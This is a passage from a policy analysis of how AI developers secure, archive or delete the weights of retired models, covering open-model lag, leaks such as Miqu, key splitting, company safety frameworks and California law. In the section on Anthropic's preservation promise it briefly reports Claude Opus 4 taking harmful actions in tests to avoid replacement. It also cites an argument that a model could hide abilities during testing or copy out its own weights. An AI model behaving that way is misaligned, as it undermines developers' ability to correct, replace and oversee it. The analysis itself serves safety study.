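Many attackers won't need their own hardware. A Brookings Institution researcher told Krywko that he expected large hosting companies to offer Kimi K3. Customers of such services pay only for what they use, which can make open models very cheap. The UK institute estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking before Kimi K3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a hosting company can keep logs and close accounts, so somebody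 planning a biological attack over several months may prefer a private computer. A thief who works for a government can probably afford to run either model.

An attacker with modest hardware could choose a smaller, less capable open model instead. Mozilla reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. An exemption based on the largest open model can therefore take effect well before most attackers can privately run anything as good as the exempt model.

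### When an exemption would reach a new flagship

The lag between open and closed models gives a rough date for when the exemption would apply. Mozilla reports that the average lag is about four months on Epoch AI's general index. Its own estimate is 4.4 months, based on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

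A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models improved faster and the lag stayed the same, the difference would be greater.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

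The table applies these lags to a flagship launched in early December 2026.

| Basis for the estimate | Lag | When an open model would match the flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | About 4 months | Early April 2027 |
| Mozilla's estimate from METR's tests | 4.4 months | Mid-April 2027 |
| AISI's hacking tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | April to early July 2027 |
| AISI's hacking tests, 2025 | 6 to 10 months | June to early October 2027 |

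The EU exemption would probably come a little later than these dates, because an open model has to surpass the closed one rather than match it, and later still on the strict reading of "capabilities". A flagship with an unusual strength could also stay ahead for longer than average. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three months after those jumps, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models.

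None of these figures shows when an open model becomes as capable in biology. AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A company would need a separate comparison for a model like Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic protected mainly because of biological and other weapons risks.

On the loose reading, the exemption could still apply early in a model's life. Anthropic replaced Opus 4 after three months and retired it after 13. If a new flagship followed the same schedule, an open model would typically overtake it after it was replaced but while it was still on sale. The developer's commercial reason to guard the weights would already be fading, and the EU commitment could end within the same year. After that, protection would depend on the company's own policy or on other laws.

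### How one release lowers the bar

The ratchet objection to these rules is that one careless release can reduce protection across the whole industry. Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so the ability of the best open model can rise but not fall. When a company publishes a stronger model, every less capable closed model can become exempt from protection at once, including models from companies that would never have taken the same risk.

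The company that publishes the model need not have signed the EU code. A developer outside Europe could release a dangerous model without testing it, and European rules would then require less security from more careful competitors. A signatory that wanted to publish such a model would first have to decide that its risks were acceptable. If it then published the model, it could also exempt its own weaker models from Commitment 6.

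A theft might have the same effect. The AI Office text refers to weights that are "publicly available for download" and doesn't require the developer to have put them there. If a thief posted one company's flagship model online, every company could argue that its weaker models had become exempt.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that the harm comes from the open release, not from the rule. This is largely right if the comparison measures the dangerous abilities correctly. An exempt model is then weaker than a public one, so its leak gives attackers no new ability. Ten such leaks would add little more than one, because attackers rarely gain much from another copy of a tool they already have.

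The small hazards add up if each exempt model is weaker than open models on average but better at something. Suppose one leaked model is slightly better than any open model at designing pathogens, another at avoiding DNA screening and another at planning laboratory work. A company might reasonably judge that each model adds little danger, but an attacker could use all three, and their combined help could matter a great deal. General benchmarks would show no change, because none of the leaked models is the best overall.

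Small capability gains between open releases can also add up. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the last, on some suitable measure, the 15th will be about twice as capable as the starting point (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). A rule that only compares closed models with open ones has no fixed limit to stop this process, and each step exempts more closed models from protection.

### The cost of guarding what is already public

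The main reply to the ratchet objection is that guarding a model protects nobody if attackers already have something better. Security specialists have limited time, and guarding an obsolete model leaves them less of it for the current flagship. If protection never ended, the rule would also cover more models every few months as companies added to their archives. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar argument when it decided not to control models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It acknowledged that some had "shown concerning capabilities", but considered controls ineffective because such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. The argument also fits Grok 2, since stronger open models were already available when xAI published it.

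AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. By the time an open model overtakes an old flagship at hacking, some of the attacks the flagship could help with may no longer work. But four to seven months is short, especially for biological defences.

A company that keeps protecting a harmless model wastes some money, though perhaps not much if the old weights share a secure system with the flagship, and it can reduce the protection at any time. But if it stops protecting a model that is still unusually dangerous and somebody steals the weights, it can't undo the damage. This is a good reason to make the company show, before protection ends, that an open model is better at the dangerous tasks and that attackers can realistically run it.

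## Storing or deleting the weights of retired models

To keep protecting a retired model, a developer has to know where every copy of its weights is. By the time the model goes off sale, there may be hundreds of copies, some on other companies' computers. The developer can delete them all or keep a few in an archive that hardly anyone can open.

### Where the copies are

Most copies exist to serve customers. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A developer that runs the model on 8,000 of these GPUs therefore has 1,000 working copies, plus the stored files that the servers load.

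Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, a news report on RAND's study, lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public APIs and customers' premises. These settings can produce several kinds of copies of the weights.

| Copy | Why somebody made it | Difficulty at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | To answer customers' requests | Shutting down the service doesn't erase the stored files |
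| With cloud partners | To sell the model on other platforms | A partner may go on selling the model after the developer stops |
| With customers | For early testing or use on private hardware | The developer doesn't control the machines |
| Training checkpoints | To restart training after a fault | Late ones can be nearly as capable as the finished model |
| Quantised versions | To make the model cheaper to run | Smaller files are quicker to steal |
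| Versions without refusal training | To test how dangerous the model could be | A thief has no safeguards to remove |

One badly protected copy of the weights can make the security of all the others irrelevant. RAND uses this example to show that strong protection in one area can't make up for a gap in another. From Security Level 2 (SL2) upwards, it asks developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

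The EU's code of practice calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A useful entry would also record which version the copy is, which key encrypts it and who is responsible for it.

A developer can search its own systems for unregistered copies by comparing files' hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The search will find exact copies but miss quantised and retrained ones, which the developer has to look for by file size or by comparing the weights. It also won't find copies on customers' computers. Keeping the registry from launch is much easier than reconstructing it at retirement.

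### The Mistral model that escaped through a customer

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and did remarkably well on tests. VentureBeat reported that some suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose.

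Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. The files were a quantised, watermarked copy of what Mensch called an old model that Mistral had shared "quite openly". Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. The main training finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, about four months before the leak.

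In early tests by users, the model still roughly matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model, and The Decoder reported that it sometimes beat Mistral Medium, a closed model. Someone converted the quantised files back to a full-size format, which makes further training easier but can't restore the precision lost in quantisation. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source, but it didn't stop anyone from using the files. Mensch apparently commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting only that the poster "might consider attribution".

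Mistral seems to have shared this model freely from the start, so the leak isn't evidence that the company relaxed its security as the model aged. A more secure archive at Mistral wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the customer already had a copy.

A developer can avoid this problem by giving early customers access through an interface instead of sending them the weights. Access can still leak, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was offered to only about 40 organisations. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), estimated that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access and called a leak "bound to happen". The outsiders who gained access could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

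### An archive is easier to protect than a service

While a model is on sale, its servers must stay connected to customers and hold the weights in a form the chips can use. Encryption protects files on disk, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technique wasn't ready for this use, and Gekker and colleagues still listed it in 2026 as the fourth-highest priority for AI security.

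RAND's SL5 requires developers to keep weights on an isolated network, except for "production use", which means serving customers. RAND concluded that developers needed more research before they could serve a model at SL5. A model that nobody is using doesn't need the exception, so its developer can encrypt the weights, copy them to a few drives and lock the drives in a vault with no network connection.

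Some controls that are contentious for a working model cause almost no disruption in an archive. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. Suppose a popular model writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. Its servers must be able to send out 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who secretly used all that capacity could remove a terabyte in about three days. An archive serves no customers, so the developer can set its limit at zero.

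The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impractical. Very few people need access to weights that are stored in an archive.

Much of the cost of securing a model comes from protecting a system that people are using, so a developer can often protect a model better, and for less money, after retiring it. This weakens the case for relaxing security, which rests mainly on strict controls costing too much for a model that earns nothing. Storing the weights on a disconnected drive doesn't by itself meet RAND's SL5, which also requires measures such as formally verified hardware and security equivalent to that for top-secret information. But an archive can have many of the strongest storage controls without the inconvenience that makes them expensive for a model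 in use.

### What each control leaves exposed

| Control | What it makes harder | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the files | Reading a stolen drive | The key, and the weights whenever somebody decrypts them |
| Splitting the key among several people | Theft by one insider | Collusion, threats, and the loss of too many parts |
| Disconnecting the archive | Remote attacks | Physical theft and infected equipment that a visitor brings in |
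| Requiring two people for every visit | Secret access | Two dishonest visitors |
| Keeping logs | Hiding a theft afterwards | The weights themselves, since a log can't bring them back |
| Checking the files' hashes | Secretly altering the model before someone restores it | Copying, which doesn't change the files |

An archived model of a terabyte or two fits on a single hard drive, so one person could carry it out of the building. Encryption makes the drive useless to anyone without the key, provided the key is stored elsewhere.

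To avoid trusting any one person with the key, the developer can use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Let the key be a number, S. The developer picks two random numbers, a and b, and defines a curve:

f(x) = S + ax + bx²

Five people each receive one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(5). Any three points determine the whole curve, and its value at x = 0 is S. Two points tell their holders nothing, because for every possible S there is a curve that passes through both. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

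Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of giving in to a thief. If one person held the entire key, the thief would have a 5% chance of getting it. If the thief needs three of the five parts, that chance falls to about 0.12%. The developer's chance of losing access is also about 0.12% if each part has a 5% chance of going missing. These figures assume that the holders' failures are independent, which may be wrong if all five work in the same office.

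Strict security can conflict with a promise to keep a model forever. RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) rules out any backup way to recover keys, because an attacker could use it too. If three of the five key holders lose their parts of the key, the model can't be recovered.

An attacker might also steal the encrypted files and wait for a way to break the encryption. The developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a stronger method, but not the stolen ones. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had helped find a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack doesn't break full AES, but an archive may have to stay secure for decades.

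### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of released models and of unreleased models that it begins to use significantly in-house. The promise doesn't seem to cover training checkpoints, quantised versions or versions without refusal training, so Anthropic could delete those without breaking it.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually used ethical means to argue for its preservation, but it took harmful actions when the testers left it no other option. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

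Storing the weights doesn't by itself give users or researchers anything. Anthropic called it a "small and low-cost first step" that keeps open the possibility of making old models available again. The company also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences about future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then developed a standard procedure and published a trial support page.

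The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app and others can apply for API access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after its interview answers expressed interest in sharing its "musings". The Decoder notes that the company has made no similar commitment for future models.

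Under this arrangement, Anthropic still needs live copies of Opus 3, so a retired model's weights may still be online. Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024, more than a year before it first applied its ASL-3 protections. Keeping Opus 4 available in the same way would be a harder decision, because its weights would have to stay on working servers with those protections in place.

No other large developer seems to have made a comparable public promise. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, then quickly restored it after users protested. OpenAI had evidently kept the weights, but that doesn't show how long it plans to keep them. xAI doesn't need to preserve Grok-1 and Grok 2 itself, because it published the weights and anyone can store them.

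### Preserve or delete?

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom makes the main argument against Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models. Haggstrom accepts most of the company's reasons but worries about a model that proves dangerous after launch. Users often discover new abilities months after a model's release, and Haggstrom argues that a capable model might even hide some during testing. Suppose Anthropic discovered that a model on sale was extremely good at designing biological weapons. A thief might steal any weights the company kept, or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation, and shouldn't have made it if the situation is plausible.

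Haggstrom also rejects preservation as a way to stop models from resisting shutdown, arguing that if a developer has to adopt a policy for fear of how its AI will react, it should never have released that AI. This is a good objection to relying on preservation for safety, but it doesn't affect the research argument for preservation. Haggstrom also thinks the possible welfare of models deserves some precaution.

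The safety benefit of deleting a retired model's weights depends on how long the model would stay dangerous. Suppose an archive has a 0.5% chance of theft each year, and a theft in the first year would do $1 billion of harm. If the harm stays the same, the expected loss over 30 years is about $140 million, and deleting the weights after ten years would avoid about $91 million of it. If the harm instead halves every two years because attackers get better tools elsewhere, the expected loss is only about $17 million, and deletion after ten years would avoid about $0.5 million.

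If a model's marginal hazard fades quickly, deleting it late achieves little. Deleting it early would prevent more harm, but researchers would lose the model when they are most likely to want to compare it with its successors. The case for deletion is strongest when a model is unusually dangerous and likely to stay so, as with some biological abilities. Even then, the developer could first make the archive more secure. Cutting the yearly chance of theft from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss from $140 million to about $30 million.

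Keeping the weights can also help after a theft. A developer that still has the original weights can confirm that a leaked model is genuine and test what criminals could do with it. If it has deleted them, it may have to get a copy from the same source the criminals used.

A reader who commented on Haggstrom's essay suggested a compromise. The developer would store a dangerous model in an offline facility where safety researchers could study it, then permanently delete it after a fixed period. This would give researchers some time without creating a permanent target. The fixed date could still be too early or too late, so it might work better as a deadline for reviewing the model than for automatically deleting it.

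Some critics think Anthropic's treatment of old models doesn't go far enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (November 2026), Fiora Starlight argued on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being taken out of service. The essay is unfinished, and the group's founders hadn't reviewed it. Its evidence comes partly from what models write when people ask about retirement. Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company.

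If this objection is right, an archive is a poor substitute for keeping a model running. But running it for users means putting the weights back on connected servers. A developer could partly address the objection by occasionally running the model in an isolated facility, though the model still wouldn't have contact with the public.

### How to delete a model

Deleting the files in the ordinary way often leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. A 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the aim of sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A developer therefore has to decide which attackers it wants to defeat, much as it does when it chooses a security level.

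If the developer has always kept the weights encrypted, it can destroy the key instead of wiping every drive. Cryptographic erasure, as this is called, makes all the copies encrypted with that key unreadable at once. It fails if anyone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy. NIST's final guide, released in September (NIST, 2025), clarifies when the technique may be acceptable if somebody else manages the keys, which matters for copies at cloud companies.

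The developer then needs evidence that the deletion worked. According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, the new guide separates verification, which confirms that the erasure process finished successfully, from validation, which confirms that it removed the data. A certificate for each device records details such as its serial number and the method used.

A certificate is evidence only about the devices it covers, and no test can rule out a copy elsewhere. An outside auditor could compare the certificates with the developer's registry and records of past transfers, then ask cloud partners and early customers for their own certificates. Under the EU code, secure deletion ends the security commitment, so this evidence could matter to regulators too.

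A developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps the training data and code could train a similar model again, though probably not an identical one. If it deletes the weights to get rid of a dangerous ability, it may also need to protect or delete some of the data and code.

### When the company is sold or goes bankrupt

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company does, and it doesn't specify who would take them over afterwards. A company that buys an AI developer will normally get the old weights too, as SpaceX presumably did when it acquired xAI. The buyer might move them to a less secure system or publish them, and a promise on the seller's website may not prevent this legally.

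Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an independent trust and a founders' company. Both would have influence in a sale, the trust through the directors it chooses and the founders through their votes. Either could press for a contract that requires the buyer to protect the archive.

When an American company goes into liquidation, a trustee takes control of its property from the company's managers and sells it to pay creditors. The best offer for a set of old weights might come from a buyer with poor security, or from one that wants to publish them. Weights that nobody will buy could be at greater risk, because the trustee may have no money to guard them.

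US bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property that is worth too little to keep. In 1986, the Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey*, a case about toxic waste. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from an identified hazard. The decision would stop a trustee from abandoning model weights only if there were such a law covering them.

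Anthropic seems unlikely to go bankrupt, given its cash reserves, but a smaller developer with a dangerous model could suddenly run out of money. Such a developer could prepare by giving parts of the archive's encryption key to outside custodians, such as a national laboratory or an independent trust. If any three of the key's five parts can open the archive, it would take three custodians with one part each to open it without the company.

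American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that takes property away from a company because it has gone bankrupt, so the developer should give the custodians their parts of the key while it is still financially healthy. The developer would also have to set aside money for the custodians and tell them when to destroy the key, since there might be nobody left at the company to ask.

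## What company safety frameworks and US rules require once a model has been replaced

Developers wrote most of the rules for guarding model weights themselves. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for and the protection they promise for a model that has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such documents.

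The latest safety frameworks from four of the largest developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, but the company still uses it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, the company applied it to an upcoming model, Astra, and couldn't rule out that the model had the highest level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

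| Framework | What determines weight security | Does the duty end at retirement? | What allows a downgrade | Can rivals' models justify weaker safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Capability | Not stated | Not stated; current protections are to stay as strong or get stronger | They can support a decision to go ahead, with extra approval if they play a major role |
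| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Capability | Not stated | A rival's release, under conditions | Yes, if OpenAI stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Capability | Not stated | A new understanding of the risk, or a decision that open release is worth it | Yes, if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Risk level, based on capability and planned use | Not stated; safeguards apply "throughout the model lifecycle" | No specific test; Meta may re-evaluate safeguards periodically | No specific test; Meta may take changing industry practice into account |
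| xAI, August 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not stated" means the company gives no rule on the point. xAI's row leaves the answers open and does not show that the company gives no rule.

### Protection follows capability

None of the other four companies gives a model stronger protection just for being its newest. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, its newest model until then, had not needed them. By the same logic, Opus 4 did not lose them just because it was replaced.

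The companies also measure danger against a fixed baseline. For its High rating in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether somebody could do the same harm without general-purpose AI. For one of its thresholds, which covers help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

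With a fixed baseline, a model's rating doesn't fall when other models improve. A model that OpenAI rated High in 2025 should still be High in 2030, even if anyone can download a better one by then. So these ratings measure something closer to misuse hazard than to marginal hazard. Companies compare the model with other AI models later, when they decide which safeguards its rating requires.

Meta's framework takes commercial considerations into account when securing weights. If a model reaches Meta's High level, the company promises tighter access to the weights and protection against theft. At Critical, the more dangerous level, it makes a weaker promise, to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta doesn't explain how it would decide what is commercially practicable, and the protection could weaken as a model ages, since Meta might call an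 expensive storage system practicable for a flagship whose revenue covers the cost but not for a retired model that earns nothing.

### What happens after retirement

Anthropic comes closest to promising lasting protection. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It can change the details of these protections but not make them less robust. A footnote describes this part of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it may not commit Anthropic to anything more.

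The company's duty to report on its models is narrower. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models publicly available on a chosen date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. An archived model will rarely fit either description, so Anthropic could keep Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection for decades without having to mention it again.

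Anthropic's Risk Reports partly remedy this. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to it or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report. The first report came out in February 2026, when Opus 4 was still on sale. If Anthropic later weakened the security described there, it should disclose that, but it would have to decide whether a change affecting only archived models was noteworthy.

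OpenAI and Meta have clearer rules for publishing a replaced model's weights than for storing them. OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments, which don't include withdrawing a model. Publishing an existing model's weights counts as a significant change in how the company offers it, so it could trigger a new review, and OpenAI names fine-tuning as a suitable test for such a release. Meta promises to update its published risk assessment if a closed model becomes an open one.

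OpenAI also treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. It promises to reassess its tests as those methods improve. This is a sensible response to the risk that new tools could make old weights more dangerous, but OpenAI sets no schedule for retesting a model it has stopped selling.

Retirement also weakens the argument for one gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 security. In 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must defend against. According to its policy's change log, the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. Once a model is retired, theft is the more likely route, and an employee with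 access to the archive is among those best placed to commit it.

### How Google DeepMind matches security to danger

Google DeepMind's framework gives the most explicit link between what a model can do and how well the company should guard it. The company starts with a way a model could cause severe harm, such as helping a terrorist make a weapon, and works out the minimum capability the model would need. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level, and for each one it recommends a security level based on RAND's scale.

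| What the model can do | Recommended security | Why security matters | Why the company doesn't recommend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States with ample resources might want it | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
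| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | It could cause harm on a large scale | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI development well beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models | Much of the benefit comes from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | A thief could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others here | The company accepts the cost, but wants the whole field to do the same |

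Google DeepMind added Level 2+ itself, using RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adding defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and staff who can respond to an attack at any hour. The company follows RAND's aims at each level but not its lists of specific controls. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks to Level 2+. Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether it also applied the higher standard to the weights of models it had already retired.

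The company sets a security level by weighing the harm from a theft against the drawbacks of stricter security, which it describes mainly as harm to innovation. It also considers who would want the weights and whether society could defend itself. These factors are reasonable, but some of the company's conclusions are open to question.

The argument about weapons depends on the thief and the eventual attacker being the same person. A terrorist with few resources probably couldn't break into Google. A state-backed group or a skilled criminal gang might, and even if it had no interest in biology, it could sell the weights or post them online, where the terrorist could download them. Level 2+ covers some of this danger because it includes defences against well-funded criminals.

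The ranking may also suit archived models less well than flagship ones. The highest levels are for models that can speed up AI research. A thief would probably gain less from such a model once newer ones did the same work better, because the danger comes from the thief getting ahead of everyone else. Help with a known pathogen gets only level 2+, yet it could stay dangerous for much longer, since biological defences can take years to develop. The framework has no separate ranking for old models. Read literally, the fourth threshold in the table would never stop applying, because it covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development.

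### Why one company's security may not be enough

Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations will work only if "the entire frontier AI field applies them", and will otherwise have limited value to society. Suppose five developers each have a model that would help an attacker equally well, and each faces a 10% chance of theft. The attacker needs only one of the five models. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

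1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%

If one developer spends heavily to cut its own chance of theft to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 35%, but if all five do the same, it falls to about 5%. The first developer pays the full cost of its security in both cases, but the public benefits much more from that security when the others act too.

This is a good argument for common standards. It is a weaker reason for one company to hold back, because even in this example its effort prevents about one theft in seven. The argument also assumes the five models are good substitutes for one another. If only one developer has a model with a certain dangerous ability, cutting its chance of theft from 10% to 1% removes nine-tenths of the danger, whatever the others do.

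The number of substitutes usually grows with time. A new flagship may be the only model that can do something dangerous, so its developer's security matters greatly. A year later, several companies may have caught up, and the one with the weakest security may determine how easily an attacker can get that ability. As a model ages, its developer therefore achieves less by acting alone, which strengthens the case for companies to act together.

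If every company tightly guarded its flagship but left equally dangerous retired models on poorly protected servers, an attacker would steal a retired model instead. A standard for the whole field would therefore have to cover stored models as well as those on sale.

Google DeepMind worries that strict security will slow down research, but strict security for an archived model slows down hardly anyone, so a company loses little by adopting it even if other companies don't.

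### Using rivals as a reason to relax

Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". This could be broader than the open-model comparison in the EU code, which counts only models that anyone can download. A closed model offered to the public through an app is also publicly available in the ordinary sense, and its weights can have weaker security. On that reading, Google DeepMind could justify lowering its security by citing a rival's poorly guarded model, even if nobody has yet stolen that model's weights.

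The company may also accept a lower security level than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If two developers both followed this rule, the more secure one could drop to the other's standard, and drop further if the other later relaxed its security.

OpenAI tries to prevent such a race by limiting when it may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then reduce its safeguards only in that area, and only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information showing that it is.

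OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival would mean little if the rival had published its weights, because almost any protection against copying would meet it. OpenAI would then be constrained almost entirely by the condition about overall risk, which would require it to check whether its closed model could still help an attacker do something that the open one couldn't.

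It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clause covers weight security. The clause refers to "safeguards", a term that includes security controls in one part of the framework but is listed separately from them elsewhere. If the clause's "safeguards" exclude security controls, a rival's release could justify looser filters on customer requests but not weaker protection for the weights.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, for instance, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation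 for the industry would probably mean security close to RAND's SL4.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies poorly to retired models, whatever its merits for new ones, because a company doesn't fall behind its competitors by keeping an old model secure. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

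Anthropic can still cite other companies' models to help justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high. It must then explain how the comparison affected its decision and discuss the benefits of maintaining its existing models. If the comparison plays a major role, both its board and the independent trust that helps choose its directors must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These rules make it harder for executives to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. But because the rules apply to Risk Reports, they may never affect a retired model.

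### California's law and "unreleased" weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some company promises legally binding. Since January 2026, it has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer.

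The law doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether this requirement covers a model that a developer sold through an app and then retired without ever publishing the weights. One could argue that the developer released the model when it went on sale, and that its weights have been outside the requirement ever since. One could also argue that the weights are still unreleased because nobody outside the company has received them.

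The second reading is more convincing. In the statute, "unreleased" describes the weights, which people who use a model through an app never get. The legislature also defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination, so it could have written "undeployed" if it meant models that customers couldn't yet use. And the first reading would end the requirement at launch, just when many more people learn what the model can do.

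But companies and journalists often call a model "released" when they mean that it has gone on sale, and a court might follow that usage. If it did, a retired model would be in the same legal position as one still on sale, because retiring a model doesn't undo its release.

The California law's definition of catastrophic risk supports applying the law to archived weights, because it includes the risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A developer that has retired a model may no longer be developing, using or deploying it, but it is still storing the weights. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a similar definition for future legislation and describes it as in line with California's.

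The training threshold doesn't depend on a model's age either. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations stays above the threshold after a successor replaces it. But some dangerous models may never reach it. Anthropic notes in its proposal that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capability.

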